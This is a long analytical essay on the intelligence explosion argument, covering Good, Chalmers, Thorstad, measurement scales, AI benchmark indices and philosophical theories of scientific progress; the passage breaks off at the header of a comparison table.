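# The intelligence explosion argument: what it assumes about scientific progress and prediction

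## The argument and the assumptions behind it

The intelligence explosion argument is about what would happen once machines could do the research that improves machines. The statistician I. J. Good named it and gave it its classic form in 1965. A machine more intelligent than its builders could build a better machine, which could build a better one still, and machine capability would soon be far above the human level. Philosophers, economists and computer scientists have debated the argument ever since. Much of the dispute is about whether intelligence is a quantity, whether science advances at a speed, and whether anyone can know today what researchers will find out later.

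### Good's argument, step by step

In 1951, Alan Turing considered it probable that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers, according to a timeline of early ideas in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012). *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) later proposed how this could happen. It defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.

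The abstract stops there, but the paper adds that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind. It also claims that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided it is "docile enough" to tell them how to keep it under control. The mathematician and novelist Vinge (1993) reprints the passage in *The Coming Technological Singularity*.

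Here is the argument with its silent steps written in.

1. An ultraintelligent machine is far better than any human at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine is far better than any human at designing machines.
4. So it can design a machine better than itself.
5. The new machine can do the same, and so can each of its successors.
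6. So machine intelligence rises very fast and leaves human intelligence far behind.

The first three steps are a definition, a plain fact and a valid inference, though whether anyone can build such a machine is a separate question. Step 4 does not quite follow from them. A machine might be the best designer in the world and still be unable to improve on its own design, perhaps because no better design exists. The philosopher David Chalmers narrows the gap by supposing that humans built the first machine. If it is a better designer than they are, it should be able to design a machine better than any they could make, and therefore better than itself. Step 5, which turns a single improvement into a loop, is only implicit in Good, as the philosopher Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*.

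The argument has a gap between steps 5 and 6. Suppose the first machine scores 100 on some scale of ability and designs a successor that scores 110. With the easy improvements gone, the successor adds only 5 points, the next machine adds 2.5, and so on. Every machine designs a better one, but none ever reaches 120. Or suppose each machine is 10% better than the last but takes twice as long to design. If the first redesign takes a year, ten redesigns take 1,023 years, and the result is about 2.6 times as capable as the original. Steps 1 to 5 hold in both cases, but neither produces an explosion. Good's conclusion requires improvements to stay large and generations to stay short. In the famous passage he writes that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but he gives no argument for either condition.

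Good also thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. Nobody did, which counts against Good as a forecaster but doesn't affect the six steps, since they concern what would follow *if* someone built one.

### Self-improvement, explosion, singularity

Recursive self-improvement is the process in steps 4 and 5, in which AI systems help to build more capable successors, which then do the same. It doesn't require any program to rewrite its own code. Ord uses the term very broadly, to include cases where humans still do almost all of the work, cases where they do none, and cases where the gains soon fizzle out. An intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in machine capability over successive generations, is one possible result. Because recursive self-improvement can happen without an explosion, evidence that it is under way is not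 by itself evidence of an explosion.

That distinction matters in practice in late 2026, because on the wide definition recursive self-improvement has already started. Ord gives some minor examples of AI finding better methods for training neural networks, finding a more efficient way to multiply matrices, and helping to write the code of new AI systems. AI companies say that AI now does part of their AI research, and some have set dates for automating it. Governments and companies therefore have to make decisions that depend on step 6. The restrictions Ord mentions include close monitoring, limits on how much capability may rise in a month, and enforced pauses at particular levels. These precautions are sensible if an explosion is a real possibility, but they would be burdensome if the gains are going to fizzle. Waiting to find out is also risky, because with larger jumps between one system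 and the next, society would lose the chance to learn from the mishaps of moderately powerful systems.

"Singularity" is a messier word, and people use it for at least three different claims.

In the first sense, it is another name for Good's runaway, a claim about machines improving the design of other machines.

Vinge uses "singularity" to mean something else, a point at which "our models must be discarded". The word goes back to a remark by the mathematician John von Neumann, reported by his colleague Stan Ulam, that accelerating technology seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity" in human history. Von Neumann apparently had ordinary progress in mind, but Vinge's singularity depends on superhuman intelligence, whether it comes from computers, networks, people closely joined to machines or biology. He expects prediction to fail because a superior mind need not be a faster version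 of a familiar one. He asks the reader to imagine a dog's mind running at enormous speed, and doubts that a thousand years of dog life would add up to any human insight. Humans trying to picture what comes after the singularity are in the dog's position. This claim about the limits of human foresight is in tension with Good's, which predicts what happens after the same event. If every model fails after that point, so does the model in which each machine builds a better one ever faster. Anyone who holds both views needs to explain which models survive. Vinge acknowledges that he has "only analogies to point to" for what follows the event.

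The third sense belongs above all to the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Eden, Moor and colleagues, in *Singularity Hypotheses*, a collection of essays from 2012, set out the reasoning as an "Argument from Acceleration":

1. Technological progress has long been accelerating.
2. There are good reasons to think that the acceleration will continue for at least several more decades.
3. If it does, technology will radically transform human bodies, minds, societies and economies.
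4. So the transformation is likely.

Kurzweil puts it at around 2045. His four steps extrapolate from trends, such as the number of computations per second that a dollar buys, and would be just as strong if human engineers did all the work. If computing stopped getting cheaper, that would weaken Kurzweil's second step but mostly not affect Good's six steps. If machines proved poor at improving machines, that would weaken Good's argument instead.

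(Mathematicians have a stricter use, in which a singularity is a point where a quantity in a formula goes to infinity. Ord adopts it for growth curves that shoot up to a vertical line at a finite date, and doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to get there.)

### A quantity, its growth, and a break in history

Because so many claims share one name, critics and defenders can easily end up arguing about different ones. Eden and colleagues thought the lack of agreement on basic questions cast doubt on whether the singularity was a coherent notion. They asked their contributors what was accelerating, by what measure, and whether anything could refute the claim. Their definition had two conditions, acceleration and discontinuity, which they found in every account of the singularity. In *The Singularity Controversy*, Eden (2016) later added a third condition, superintelligence,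 which the earlier definition had taken for granted.

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Thorstad (2024) takes a three-part definition from the same volume. An advocate of a singularity hypothesis names a quantity, claims that it will grow at an accelerating rate, and claims that this growth will lead to a break in human history. Of the definitions, this is the most useful for testing the argument because the advocate must say what is growing before saying how fast.

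In the version that Thorstad examines, the general intelligence of artificial agents grows through recursive self-improvement, and the growth has to be remarkable. If intelligence rose by 2% a year, a thousandfold increase would take almost 350 years. If it doubled every two years, which is about the historical pace of computer hardware, the same increase would take 20 years. Most advocates have faster growth in mind. In a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that Thorstad cites, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has increased a thousandfold by 17.9 months and reaches infinity at 18 months.

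The growth in machine intelligence also has to last, and many things grow explosively only for a while. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and in a well-known 1960 model it would become infinite in 2026 if the pattern held. The pattern did not hold, and the projection Thorstad quotes has population levelling off at about 11 billion by 2100. To reach the break in history, machine intelligence would have to keep up its pace through a much larger increase. The computer scientists Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel set their minimum at 100 to 1,000 times the human level. Chalmers discusses a machine that is as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse.

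Sceptics have attacked each of the three parts, usually one at a time. Some philosophers doubt that general intelligence is a coherent notion. If they are right, there is no such quantity to grow. The futurist Theodore Modis accepts that technology can appear to accelerate but argues that it always levels off afterwards, so the growth would not be sustained. The physicist Eric Chaisson accepts the acceleration, and even the superintelligence, but denies that the event would be a special break, because on a cosmic scale it would matter no more than earlier leaps in complexity. Thorstad accepts the coherence of general intelligence for the sake of argument but disputes the growth claims. He considers them extraordinary and thinks the leading philosophical defences do not supply the extraordinary evidence they need.

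### The assumptions

Behind step 6, and behind the three-part form, lie seven assumptions. Four of them are about progress.

1. *Intelligence is measurable.* There has to be a scale on which people and machines both have a place, and on which distances mean something. It is easy to write that a machine is a thousand times as intelligent as a person. It is much harder to say what one would have to observe for the sentence to be true, or what such a machine could then do.

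2. *Scientific progress has a rate.* If machines are to speed up research, there must be a speed. One can count papers, patents or transistors, but a count of these things is a measure of progress only if progress consists in having more of them.

3. *Returns do not fall too fast.* Research productivity is the amount of progress obtained from a fixed amount of research effort. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a deep pond without putting anything back: the easy fish go first, and each later catch takes longer. An explosion requires the machines to become better at fishing faster than the pond empties.

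4. *Thinking is the scarce input.* Research also uses laboratories, computing power, electricity and time for experiments to run. If one of these is a bottleneck, meaning that its scarcity limits progress however plentiful everything else is, then a million brilliant machine researchers will mostly stand in a queue.

If one of these four assumptions is false, the explosion may be slower than Good supposed, or may not happen, or the claim that it will happen may have no clear meaning. The other three assumptions are about prediction. If all three were false, an explosion might still be coming, but nobody would have good grounds for saying so.

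5. *People can forecast future knowledge.* To predict that machines will design better machines, again and again, is to predict that the better designs exist and are within reach. Nobody has those designs yet. The forecaster has to know something about discoveries without having made them.

6. *Past trends are a guide.* This needs a choice of past. Vinge thinks the best analogy is the rise of humankind, whose members solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does. Thorstad's example is population growth, which boomed and then slowed. Forecasters call the set of cases they treat as similar to their own a reference class, and here the choice of class settles most of the forecast.

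7. *Evidence can decide the question before the event.* Vinge at least tried to say what to look for. If the singularity was on its way, automation would climb into higher and higher-level jobs, and radical ideas would become commonplace ever faster. If it was not, hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s, because nobody could automate the increasingly complex work of designing chips. The difficulty is that growth which will later flatten out can look, in its early stretch, almost exactly like growth which will not. Ord makes this point about exponential curves, which often prove to be the bottom half of an S, and thinks that the same could easily be true of an intelligence explosion. Two forecasters could then agree on every measurement to date and still disagree completely about what comes next.

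## Is intelligence a quantity that can increase itself?

Good never explained why improvements should stay large from one generation of machines to the next. Chalmers (2010) tried to give a reason in *The Singularity*. He also set the argument out in premises, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false.

1. Before long, there will be AI that is at least as intelligent as an average human.
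2. If there is, then soon after there will be AI that is more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
3. If there is AI of that kind, then soon after there will be superintelligence, which exceeds the most intelligent human by as much as that human exceeds a mouse.

Chalmers concludes that superintelligence is coming unless a "defeater" prevents it. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a ban or a loss of interest. His argument uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, a more cautious timeline than most advocates give. Jesse Prinz, a philosopher who commented on the paper, thought the most serious problem was that human life might end before superintelligence arrived. Chalmers was content with this objection because his conclusion already allows for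 it.

He keeps his definition of a defeater narrow because "there will be superintelligence unless something prevents it" would be trivial. But he also counts shortages of resources as defeaters, and admits that the line between lacking a capacity and lacking the means to use it is blurry. Someone who expects chips or electricity to run short can therefore accept all three premises without expecting an explosion.

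### From human level to superintelligence

Chalmers has two arguments for the first premise. One is that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce human behaviour, and that such a simulation would be AI. The other is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster. In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), a response to 26 commentaries, Chalmers reduced the second argument to a supporting role. One reason was a selection effect that Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom had discussed. Intelligence might evolve on almost no planets, but anyone considering the question would live on one where it had, and could wrongly conclude that it evolves easily.

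The second premise depends on what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction produces human-level intelligence, but nobody knows how to improve it to produce geniuses. Machine learning looks extendible, because a better learning algorithm or a longer learning process should yield a better system. Brain emulation does not seem to be extendible, because a more accurate copy of a brain would not be more intelligent. This is slightly awkward for Chalmers, since his case for the first premise relies mostly on emulation. He expects emulated brains on fast hardware to help find another method that is extendible.

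For the third premise, Chalmers formalises Good's argument. AI₁ is the first machine to surpass humans, AI₀ is its creator, and δ is the difference in intelligence between them. Each later machine has to exceed its own creator by at least δ. If every machine can build such a successor, the sequence never stops, and enough steps of size δ will reach superintelligence. To ensure that the steps eventually reach that level, he suggests treating δ as a ratio and superintelligence as a fixed multiple of human intelligence, say 100 times.

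Because this reasoning doesn't involve time, Chalmers bases "soon after" on a separate assumption that the machines will run on hardware much faster than brains.

### The proportionality thesis

Everything now depends on whether each machine really can build that successor. The assumption that it can is the proportionality thesis: increases in intelligence "always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems". In symbols, let I be a system's intelligence and D the intelligence of the best system it can design. Whenever A is more intelligent than B,

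D(A) / D(B) ≥ I(A) / I(B).

Suppose human designers score 100 and the best machine they can design scores 110. That machine is 10% more intelligent than they are, so by the thesis its best design must score at least 10% higher than theirs, or at least 121. The next must score at least 133.1, and so on. Here is how a starting score of 100 changes under that pattern and two others.

| Gain in each generation | After 10 generations | After 50 generations | In the long run |
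|---|---|---|---|
| 10% every time | 259 | 11,739 | No limit |
| 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on, halving | 121.3 | 121.4 | Never reaches 122 |
| 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on (10% divided by the generation number) | 133 | 156 | No limit, but a tenfold rise takes about six billion generations |

The halving case is Chalmers's example of how the thesis might fail. The last row adds a case with no ceiling, where every machine can design a better one forever, but nobody would call the result an explosion. So an opponent of the thesis doesn't have to believe that human intelligence is near a maximum, which Chalmers rightly finds implausible.

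The thesis also doesn't have to hold forever. Chalmers needs it to hold only long enough for a hundredfold increase, which takes 49 generations at 10% each, and only in some class of machines whose first generation people can build. This makes the assumption meaningfully weaker, though 49 successful generations in a row is still a lot to require.

The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that a series of shrinking increases reaches a limit. Chalmers replied that the definitions exclude this, because each machine in the series beats its creator by at least δ. That is logically correct, but a definition only specifies what would count as the next machine and doesn't show that anyone can build it. Chalmers has a better answer to Selmer Bringsjord, who argued from the theory of computation that a machine of one computational class cannot create one of a more powerful class. If humans belong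 to the ordinary class, then so do mice, apes and Einstein, which leaves plenty of room for improvement within that class.

The positive case for the thesis is short. Chalmers thinks that a 10% increase in the relevant abilities would probably lead to breakthroughs worth much more than 10%. He gives the example of Alan Turing, whose relatively small advantage in design ability over an average person made the difference between a computer and "nothing of importance".

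Thorstad objects to this example on two grounds. First, it comes from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made, so it is poor evidence about the fortieth generation. Second, it conflates intelligence with design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries were presumably more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing computers, and it isn't obvious that the machines he designed could design anything at all. Both objections seem fair, so the example shows at most that the thesis held once.

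Chalmers also passes on a parody, from a teacher in the audience at Berkeley. Let a superteacher be someone who surpasses every existing teacher at teaching. Teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could teach even better teachers, and there would "unquestionably" be a teaching explosion. Chalmers doubts that a proportionality thesis holds for teaching. A teacher who is 10% better than another need not turn out pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and brains have limits. Defenders of Good can reply that machine design is different. Perhaps it is, but the parody has the same form as the original, so the difference has to come from facts about machine design and not from the form of the argument. (Falling research productivity, which economists have measured, is the nearest thing to direct evidence.)

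Chalmers was mildly disappointed that none of the 26 commentaries focused on the proportionality thesis. He suspects that the success of his arguments may depend largely on it.

### One ability or many?

A 10% increase in intelligence has to be a 10% increase in some quantity. In humans, that quantity might be general intelligence, or *g*, which many psychologists use to explain why people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. The statistician Cosma Shalizi argues that *g* is a statistical artefact. Even if *g* is real in humans, the correlations behind it may not hold in machines.

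There is some evidence that measures of intelligence don't carry over neatly between humans and AI models. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, a post about adding people to a scale built for AI models, reports that most humans score almost perfectly on abstract reasoning tests but little better than chance on difficult science questions. Many models had the opposite profile. No single score can rank people and models correctly on both kinds of test, so the post replaces one scale with four. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, offers an explanation. Human brains are similar to each other and language models are similar to each other, so each group has a natural axis from worse to better, but the two axes match poorly.

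The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected that any measure of intelligence humans devise will be so centred on humans that it distorts what it measures. Chalmers answered that such a measure would still capture something humans care about. That is a good reason to take an explosion on a human-centred scale seriously. It gives less support to the proportionality thesis, which is a claim about exact proportions, because a distorted scale gets those wrong before anything else.

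### Faster thinking and better thinking

Alongside the intelligence explosion, Chalmers describes a "speed explosion". Suppose computing speed doubles every two years and AI systems take over the design work. The first doubling takes two years. The AI designers then think twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third takes six months, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Physical limits rule out infinite speed, but speed might increase greatly before reaching them. Chalmers treats the two explosions as logically independent, and stipulates that an increase in speed alone is not an increase in intelligence.

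Hutter (2012) considers the effects of different kinds of speed-up in *Can Intelligence Explode?*. If a whole virtual world runs faster, including its inhabitants, they notice no change. If only the thinker runs faster, it has more time to reflect on each observation and makes better decisions, but it gets fewer observations per hour of thought. There may be a limit to how much good thinking can do with limited information. Hutter also points out that humans are more intelligent than dogs without being faster. Adding more thinkers instead of faster ones makes a larger society, and he sees no clear link between the number of people who take a decision and the intelligence of the result.

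Chalmers's reply to McDermott supports the opposite conclusion. He imagines a being that achieves in one second what the Manhattan Project did with hundreds of geniuses over five years, and writes that it would be about as far beyond us as humans are beyond dogs, if not mice. He stipulates that this being need not be more intelligent than a team of physicists, and he grants Hutter that the line between speed and intelligence is hard to draw. Anyone worried about the consequences could reasonably not care whether the being is called faster or more intelligent. But much of the Manhattan Project's effort went into producing uranium and plutonium, physical work that faster thinking would not have done.

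The distinction does matter when people use hardware growth to measure growth in intelligence. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. Thorstad observes that if intelligence had grown at the same rate, computers would now be about 33 million times as intelligent as they were in 1972. He asks anyone who accepts that figure to explain which kind of intelligence has grown so much, and why a machine only a few thousand times as intelligent as a human should have the godlike powers that advocates expect.

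Thorstad thinks intelligence grows much more slowly than the hardware it runs on. He cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues that covers computer chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In each field, computing power rose exponentially while performance rose linearly.

### What could "ten times as intelligent" mean?

Some scales only put things in order. Others, like Celsius, also have equal steps, so going from 1 to 2 degrees is as much of a change as going from 2 to 3. But 2°C is not twice as hot as 1°C, because zero on the Celsius scale is set by convention. Saying "twice as hot" requires a scale with a true zero, such as Kelvin. Saying "ten times as intelligent" also requires such a scale, and so does the proportionality thesis, which compares ratios.

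An IQ score is not a quantity of intelligence. Psychologists set the average at 100 and the spread at 15 points by convention, so an IQ of 150 does not mean that someone is 50% more intelligent than average. The equal spacing of the scores also comes from how psychologists construct them. Chalmers relies on that spacing when he answers the economist Robin Hanson, who thought that rising IQ scores and cultural development would eventually produce superintelligence anyway. Chalmers replies that at three points a decade, scores would rise by only 90 points in 300 years, far less than the gap between mouse and human. He is probably right, but nobody knows how to express that gap in IQ points.

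The choice of scale can also make linear progress look exponential. Elo chess ratings, for example, translate directly into odds of winning, and a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. If a program gains 400 points every decade, its rating rises linearly, but its odds against an opponent who stays the same multiply by ten each decade. The chess progress that Thorstad counts as linear is therefore exponential when measured by the odds of winning. His challenge about the 33 million stands, since advocates must say what they are measuring, but the contrast between exponential growth in hardware and linear growth in performance is weaker than it looks.

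Hutter and a colleague define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and score it from zero to one, with a perfect but uncomputable agent at the top. On that scale an infinite rise is impossible. In a more extreme case, Hutter supposes that a chess program's score I climbs steadily towards 1, or perfect play. If the program is scored by 1/(1 − I) instead, its score goes to infinity at a finite date. Hutter thinks the original scale is more sensible here, and that the infinity is a mathematical curiosity.

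The trick works on any series that stalls, including the earlier machines that went from 100 to 110 to 115 and never reached 120. If their score is instead one divided by their distance from 120, they get 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and so on, doubling every generation. Chalmers acknowledges that the trick also works in reverse, so that if the argument holds on one measure, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled one, perhaps a logarithmic one. He therefore allows only measures that agree well enough with intuition. But people are much better at ranking minds by intuition than at judging the size of the gaps between them. Most people are confident that a human is more intelligent than a dog, but few would have a view on whether the human is three times or three hundred times as intelligent.

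### Straight lines and exponentials on a benchmark index

The same difficulty affects the best current attempt to put AI models on one scale. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, publishes a Capabilities Index which combines the scores of AI models on 41 benchmarks, or standard tests. The index gives each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a steepness a, and chooses the values that best fit the formula

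score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))).

With a steepness of 1, a model whose capability C is two units above a benchmark's difficulty should score 88%, and a model one unit below it should score 27%. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which sets out the method, found that C has risen linearly over time, although the calculation used no dates.

Is AI progress linear, then? The formula can't settle it. Define a new capability K = e^C and a new difficulty L = e^D, and the same formula becomes

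score = K^a / (K^a + L^a).

This predicts the same score for every model on every benchmark, so no test result could support one version over the other. But K rises exponentially when C rises linearly.

Epoch AI set the scale of its index by assigning 130 to one model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 150 to another, GPT-5, and it calls absolute values on the index meaningless. When the index came out, 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the "time horizon" measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. The time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes in half of its attempts. At that rate, the 20 points between the two models correspond to four doublings, or a sixteenfold increase in time horizon.

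The time horizon has a true zero and has grown exponentially, so it looks like the kind of measure that Thorstad invited advocates to supply. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* gives a reason to be cautious about treating it as a measure of capability. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of 719. If minutes measured capability, that one update would be a bigger advance than all the progress from the start of computing to Opus 4.5. The essay suggests that the time a human needs rises exponentially with the difficulty of the task. In that case, steady progress in ability would make the time horizon grow exponentially, and the exponential would mostly reflect how much longer people take on harder tasks.

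Epoch AI maintains that a change in the index's slope indicates faster or slower progress, and the index has climbed more steeply since 2024. The essay disputes that inference. Researchers write new benchmarks to tell current models apart, and those released since 2024 separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as the older ones, which could create an apparent acceleration. The essay calls its evidence far from conclusive, which is about right. A doubling in time horizon is still real, but treating it as a measure of something else causes problems.

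### The argument without intelligence

Chalmers anticipated some of this and gives a version of the argument that doesn't mention intelligence. It requires a capacity, G, that amplifies itself, meaning that systems with more G can create systems with proportionately more still. People must be able to start the process by creating a system with more G than they have. The argument also requires a second capacity, H, that people care about and that rises with G. In his example, G is programming ability and H is some specific reasoning ability.

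Narrowing the argument to programming ability removes the objection that there is no such thing as general intelligence, since nobody has to compare whole minds. Programming ability is also easier to test, and newer versions of the argument are specific in a similar way. But "proportionately" still needs a scale on which ratios are meaningful. Chalmers's formal version requires only that higher numbers mean more of the capacity, though he mentions that one might ask for more. If only order matters, the stalled machines above count as amplifying themselves, because their rescaled scores double every generation.

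The argument therefore depends mainly on the link between G and H. Chalmers asks for what he calls loose tracking, which means that for any level of H, some level of G is high enough to guarantee it. This excludes the stalled machines, unless their tiny improvements bring unlimited gains in something people want. But it doesn't limit how much G must rise for each step in H. Suppose that a system can cure one more disease each time its programming ability rises tenfold. If there are enough diseases to cure, this satisfies loose tracking. If programming ability grows by 10% a generation, it explodes, but the machines cure only one more disease about every 24 generations. Chalmers writes that when G explodes, H "will explode with it", but his premises establish only that H eventually reaches any given level. A fast rise in H requires a much tighter correlation.

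He calls the strength of these correlations a substantive open question, and suspects that enough of them will hold to make an explosion interesting. His view is easier to defend because the correlation need only hold within one type of system, and because G need not bring H directly if it brings the ability to create systems that have H. For example, a machine that is good at programming but not at biology might still write a program that is good at biology. Today's models also offer some support, since those that do better on one kind of task tend to do better on others.

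That last fact is weaker support than it seems, because training one ability hard may not improve the others that go with it in a population. Most people can hold about seven digits in their heads, and those who can hold more tend to do slightly better on other mental tests. Memory athletes train themselves to recall hundreds, but their other mental abilities don't improve to match. Machines that select and train their successors for skill at building machines would be concentrating on one ability in much the same way.

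## What scientific progress is and whether it has a speed

Machines could become very good at building machines without doing much for medicine or physics. Many advocates of the argument still expect all of science to speed up, and some estimate by how much. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI able to do research would probably drive a century of technological progress in less than a decade. This assumes that progress is a quantity and that progress in different fields can be added together.

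### A century in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse ask the reader to imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 compressed into the ten years from 1925 to 1935. In this scenario, physicists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926 and test an atomic bomb about 200 days later. Astronauts walk on the moon in mid-1929. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum.

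This illustrates well how haste would affect politics. It doesn't require a unit of progress, just as we don't need to measure how much plot is in each scene of a film to know that playing it ten times faster makes it last a tenth as long.

The second half of the thought experiment is harder. The reader has to imagine all the developments one would expect by 2125, if progress continued at roughly its past rate, arriving within ten years. Nobody knows what those developments would be, and AI would not produce them in the same order. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect mathematics, computer science and computational biology to speed up much more than particle physics or drug development, which depend on slow or expensive experiments. The accelerated decade would therefore contain a different mix of discoveries from the century, and anyone who equates the two has to judge whether the additional mathematics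 makes up for the missing medical advances.

They argue that overall progress is an average over fields, so a century of progress could happen in a decade even if medicine and particle physics stood still. But the average depends on how much weight each field gets. Suppose that mathematics advances 19 times as fast as before and medicine advances no faster. The average speed-up is 10, or a century of progress in a decade, if the two fields count equally, but it is 2.8 if medicine gets nine-tenths of the weight.

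The problem gets worse as the list of what counts as progress gets longer. MacAskill and Moorhouse use "technological progress" very broadly, to include scientific breakthroughs and other intellectual advances. Their list for the past century includes penicillin and the transistor radio, but also Gödel's incompleteness theorems, second-wave feminism, fascism and postmodernism. It is not obvious what common unit could measure both penicillin and postmodernism.

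### Truth, knowledge, problems and understanding

Philosophers of science have long disagreed about what makes one state of science better than an earlier one. Ilkka Niiniluoto surveys the debate in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Scientific Progress* (2002, since revised). He also takes part in it, defending the view that science progresses by getting closer to the truth.

Karl Popper held a version of that view. He expected even good theories to turn out false, so he needed a sense in which one false theory could be closer to the truth than another. His proposal was that the better theory has more true consequences and fewer false ones. Unfortunately, this definition turned out not to work for comparing two false theories, which was the main thing he needed it for. Niiniluoto measures distances instead. A theory loses points for the distance between the truth and the nearest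 possibility that the theory allows, and more points for all the wrong possibilities it leaves open:

truthlikeness = 1 − (a × distance to the nearest possibility + b × penalty for wrong possibilities).

Niiniluoto considers someone who believes that 9 or 20 planets orbit the sun, when the possible answers are 0 to 20 and the truth is 8. This person then learns, correctly, that the number is 8 or 20, and concludes that it is 20. If a is two-thirds and b is one-third, learning this truth lowers the score from 0.93 to 0.56, which is worse than the 0.67 for "I don't know". If a and b are both a half, the score falls from 0.92 to 0.65, which is better than the 0.50 for "I don't know". So the choice of weights affects the size of a step, and sometimes whether a confident mistake scores better than ignorance.

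One could fix the weights and calculate a gain per year on a particular question. Those gains would end when the score reached 1, so long-run progress must come from new questions, and this account has no way to convert a gain on one question into a gain on another. Niiniluoto thinks it is interesting to compare Newton's theory with Einstein's, but not with Darwin's. He can compare theories from before and after a scientific revolution if they answer the same question and can be translated into a common language. But nobody has direct access to the truth, so historians have to estimate each theory's distance from it using the theories they now accept. If those theories are later rejected, the estimated speed of past science changes too.

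Alexander Bird takes scientific progress to be the accumulation of knowledge, which must be both true and justified, so a lucky guess doesn't count. The speed of accumulation seems easier to measure than the speed of approach to the truth, but a count of what has accumulated may not measure progress. Astronomers can count the stars they catalogue in a year, which is one of Bird's examples of progress, yet few people would think a catalogue ten times as long represented ten times as much progress. It is even less clear how many catalogued stars would amount to as much progress as the discovery of one law of motion.

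Scientific revolutions are a problem for Bird because Newton's mechanics is not strictly true, so on his definition nobody ever knew it. He replies that physicists knew it to be approximately true. Juha Saatsi objects that assessing how good the approximation was requires general relativity, which Newton didn't have. On Bird's account, then, later scientists can compare knowledge before and after a revolution, but they may have to restate what the earlier scientists knew.

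Larry Laudan's account looks the most like arithmetic. A theory's score is the number and importance of the empirical problems it solves, minus the number and importance of the anomalies and conceptual problems it generates. This would yield a rate if people knew how to count problems. Newton's mechanics solves the orbit of Mars, which might count as one problem, or as infinitely many because the theory gives the planet's position at every moment. Laudan can score theories on both sides of a scientific revolution, but the scores depend on which problems scientists consider important, and a revolution changes that too. Bird objects that Laudan's account would count accumulating false solutions from a false theory as progress. He gives the example of Nicole Oresme, who believed in the fourteenth century that hot goat's blood could split diamonds.

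Finnur Dellsén argues that science progresses when understanding increases, and that to understand something is to grasp how to explain and predict it correctly. Someone can learn many accidental correlations without understanding anything better. Understanding comes in degrees, and it can survive a scientific revolution because an idealised theory may help people understand something without being exactly true. But Dellsén has no unit for understanding. He can say that physicists understood planetary motion better in 1920 than in 1820, but not how many times better, so he can't say how fast their understanding grew.

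### Kuhn's revolutions

Thomas Kuhn thought that progress within a scientific tradition meant something different from progress between traditions. Matthew Jordan, a doctoral student, retells Kuhn's account in Asterisk's *What do Works in Progress and Social Text have in common?*. In what Kuhn calls normal science, researchers solve puzzles within a paradigm, a shared framework of methods, equations and standards of evidence. Results that the paradigm cannot explain build up until they cause a crisis, which sometimes leads to a revolution in which a new paradigm replaces the old one. Kuhn calls the two paradigms incommensurable because scientists on either side disagree about what would count as proof.

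In normal science, a rate of progress is a reasonable idea. Researchers agree on what a puzzle is and when someone has solved it, so they can count solutions per year. In a revolution, they no longer agree on this. Some old puzzles also stop being meaningful, and philosophers call these "Kuhn-losses".

Jordan gives a seventeenth-century example of such a disagreement. Robert Boyle claimed to have made a vacuum with an air pump. Thomas Hobbes rejected both the claim and the use of private experiments to establish facts. The pump leaked, so the experiments could not settle the matter even for people who trusted experiments. Anyone counting that year's discoveries would first have had to decide whether Boyle had made a vacuum.

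Calling theories on either side of a revolution "incommensurable" doesn't mean they can't be compared. The word comes from geometry. No unit of length fits a whole number of times into both the side and the diagonal of a square, but the diagonal is plainly longer. Kuhn thought that a successful new theory was usually a better tool for solving puzzles than its predecessor and kept a relatively large part of the old one's power. He denied only that successive theories come ever closer to the truth. According to *Why Did Kuhn's Structure of Scientific Revolutions Cause a Fuss?*, he thought that in some ways Einstein had more in common with Aristotle than either had with Newton.

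That paper also gives a reason not to rely too heavily on Kuhn. Historians routinely divide the past into periods separated by breaks, and anyone who does this will find breaks. Kuhn once compared a revolution to the moment when a drawing of a duck suddenly looks like a rabbit. He later withdrew the analogy because revolutions involve many people over a long time. The paper argues that the sudden switch was what the historian experienced when learning to read old texts, whereas the lives of scientists who go through a revolution continue across it without a break. If that is right, revolutions make it less difficult to compare the science before and after them than Kuhn's early readers supposed, though there is still no unit for measuring progress.

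### Cheaper training, a thousand theorems and relativity

Here is how the five accounts deal with three quite different advances.

| Account of progress | The same AI performance at a lower training cost | A thousand new theorems | The theory of relativity |
|---|---|---|---|
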